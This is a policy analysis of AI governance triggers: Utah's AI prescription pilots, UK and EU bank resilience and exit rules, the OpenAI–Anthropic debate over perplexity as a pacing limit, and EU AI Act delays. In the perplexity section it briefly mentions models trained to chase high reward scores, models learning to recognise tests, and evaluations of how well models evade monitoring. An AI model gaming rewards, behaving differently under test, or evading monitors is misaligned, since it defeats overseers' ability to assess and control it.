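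Utah has already revised its procedure once. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that. Counting each class separately was sensible, because good results with one type of drug are weak evidence of good results with another.

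On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter protesting that nobody had consulted the board about the state's pilot and that the pilot put residents at risk. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met with the board before Nolla's own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. The head of the American Medical Association still doubts that such software can meet the standards expected of human doctors.

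### What banks must map, test and plan to leave

A pilot is fairly easy to end because few people depend on it yet. Financial regulators face the harder problem of ensuring that banks can still leave suppliers they have used for years.

Since March 2022, the UK's operational resilience rules have required banks, insurers and payment firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each. Firms must map the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances. The Bank of England's supervisors also expect firms to plan how they would leave each important supplier, including in a "stressed exit", such as after the supplier fails.

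The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to test their own continuity plans at least once a year. Some firms, selected by supervisors, must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. Contracts for critical functions must include audit rights and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The firm must also have an exit plan and test it.

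Even if each bank has a plan to leave a cloud company, they could not all leave in the same week. European authorities therefore supervise the most critical suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs an investigation may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of obstruction, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using a supplier.

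Britain has had similar rules since January 2025, but regulators can't use them to supervise a critical supplier until the Treasury designates it. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

Both sets of rules cover a bank's use of a rented AI model, although they were written with other technology in mind. The bank would have to include the model in its map, test what happens without it and, under DORA, enter the supplier in its register. The exit requirements fit AI models least well. A bank that changes cloud companies can copy its database and expect the records to stay the same, but a replacement model will decide some cases differently, so the exit plan also has to cover testing it.

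These financial rules do not apply to a public benefits office, but the office could still follow the same order, starting with the service and then identifying which suppliers the service depends on.

### Which measurement should set off a limit?

A trigger needs a measurement that people trust. AI developers argued publicly about this in November and December 2026, after OpenAI proposed limits on the development of more capable models.

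In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case for limiting AI development in stages. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, and would then set the next limit. This plan resembles Utah's stages, except that developers would need new evidence of safety before building stronger AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders also argued for limits and shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

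Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, and it would be 0.69 if the model gave each one a 50% chance.

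GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, which is his main reason for using perplexity. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date and cover only abilities that somebody thought to test, while perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2.

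Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own losses and offers to work on shared measures. His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

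| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that time came from later training.

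Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue high scores. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining scored lower (better) on its automated test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. That might mean more pretraining makes models safer, but Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests.

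Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would remove this difference.

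Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z. An auditor would spot this at once but might miss a subtler trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place and could advance very quickly once it was lifted.

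Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a shared test text would be fairly easy to produce, and that a flawed standard gives people something to improve. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure neglects later training, among other weaknesses, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with other measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. He also wants auditors inside the companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to in the argument over perplexity.

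The best answer seems to be to use several measures and start a review when any one of them crosses its limit, since a company would find it harder to manipulate them all. This would cause more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 23%. An unnecessary review every four years or so would be worth it for this protection, though an unnecessary halt to training would cost much more.

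Governments have had similar trouble using computing power as a trigger for regulation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that it appealed to them because training large models required scarce resources that regulators could track, and scale roughly predicted ability. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since repealed, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, so the threshold would have missed them.

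### The EU's moving deadline

Rules can also be too easy to change. Under the EU AI Act, duties for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in decisions about benefits, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027. Legislators have postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

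There was a good argument for the delay, since without standards a benefits office might have paid for a logging system in 2026 and then replaced it a year later. But the delay put organisations that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they had spent money that rivals who did nothing had saved. It also left applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months, in which an office like this one makes about 330,000 decisions. Organisations may now expect another delay and put off preparing again.

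The European Commission had first proposed a more adaptive rule, under which the duties would begin a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have addressed the actual problem, but nobody could have written its start date into a contract, and companies would have had a reason to lobby over whether the standards were ready.

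A fixed compliance date is better for people who have to hire staff and buy software. Legislators could keep some flexibility by stating in advance what would justify a delay and how long it could last. They could also leave in place the duties that don't depend on missing standards, such as naming the person responsible for overseeing an office's AI assistant.

The Act's transitional rules can also discourage revision. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An office that starts using its assistant just before the duties begin therefore has a reason to avoid making significant changes to its design for more than two years.

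### Reviews that change nothing

Even a well-designed review can fail if the people in charge don't want to act on it. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that the company appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin alleges that the latest version of that policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. If he is right, the company can cross a threshold without having to stop.

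Calvin also criticises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, arguing that it would override much of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the bill as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't commit the company to making similar ones later.

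Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would answer much of the objection if the evaluators can publish what they find.

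In a benefits office, the pressure would probably be less dramatic. After a bad month, a manager might propose raising the trigger from six wrong drafts in the weekly sample to eight. If the error rate had tripled from 2% to 6%, the higher trigger would reduce the chance of noticing the increase in any one week from 56% to 25%. The office could delay any change to the trigger until the next review period and require approval from someone whose performance the trigger doesn't measure.

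A stronger protection is to let permission expire unless somebody renews it. The head of the service then has to sign a statement that the extension should continue, and can't prolong it just by postponing a meeting. Utah's pilot ends after a year unless the state renews it, which it can do for up to two more years.

### A right to leave that the office can use

An expiry date does little to keep a decision open if the office can't manage without the assistant, and neither does a contractual right to leave the supplier. The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch after at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. These rules probably cover many rented AI models, but they let the office take its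 own data, not the model.

An office that needs nine months to replace its model gains little from a right to leave in three. Its purchasing contract should therefore deal with what takes the time:

- The supplier gives twelve months' notice before it retires a model, and keeps the old version available for three months after any update.
- The office owns its instructions, test cases, logs and corrected decisions, and can export them in a format other software can read.
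- The price stays the same while the office moves to another supplier.
- The office may end the contract without a penalty if an audit finds a serious fault that the supplier doesn't correct in time.

No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, when a government order took effect immediately. Exit terms also don't help much if the office never practices using them.

Dependence also weakens the office's position in negotiations. Suppose all of the 100,000 a year it spends on the assistant goes to the supplier, and the supplier triples the price when the contract ends. An office that needs nine months to leave would pay an extra 150,000, while one with a tested second supplier that can take over in three working days would pay about 2,400. The supplier can work this out too, so it is less likely to try the increase on the second office.

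The same reasoning applies to staff. If the office gives the assistant every disability claim and lets the specialists leave, the head of the service will have no workable alternative to renewing the extension. Before each review, caseworkers could handle all the disability claims themselves for a week. If they can't keep up, the office should rebuild its capacity to process claims without the assistant before extending the assistant's use any further.
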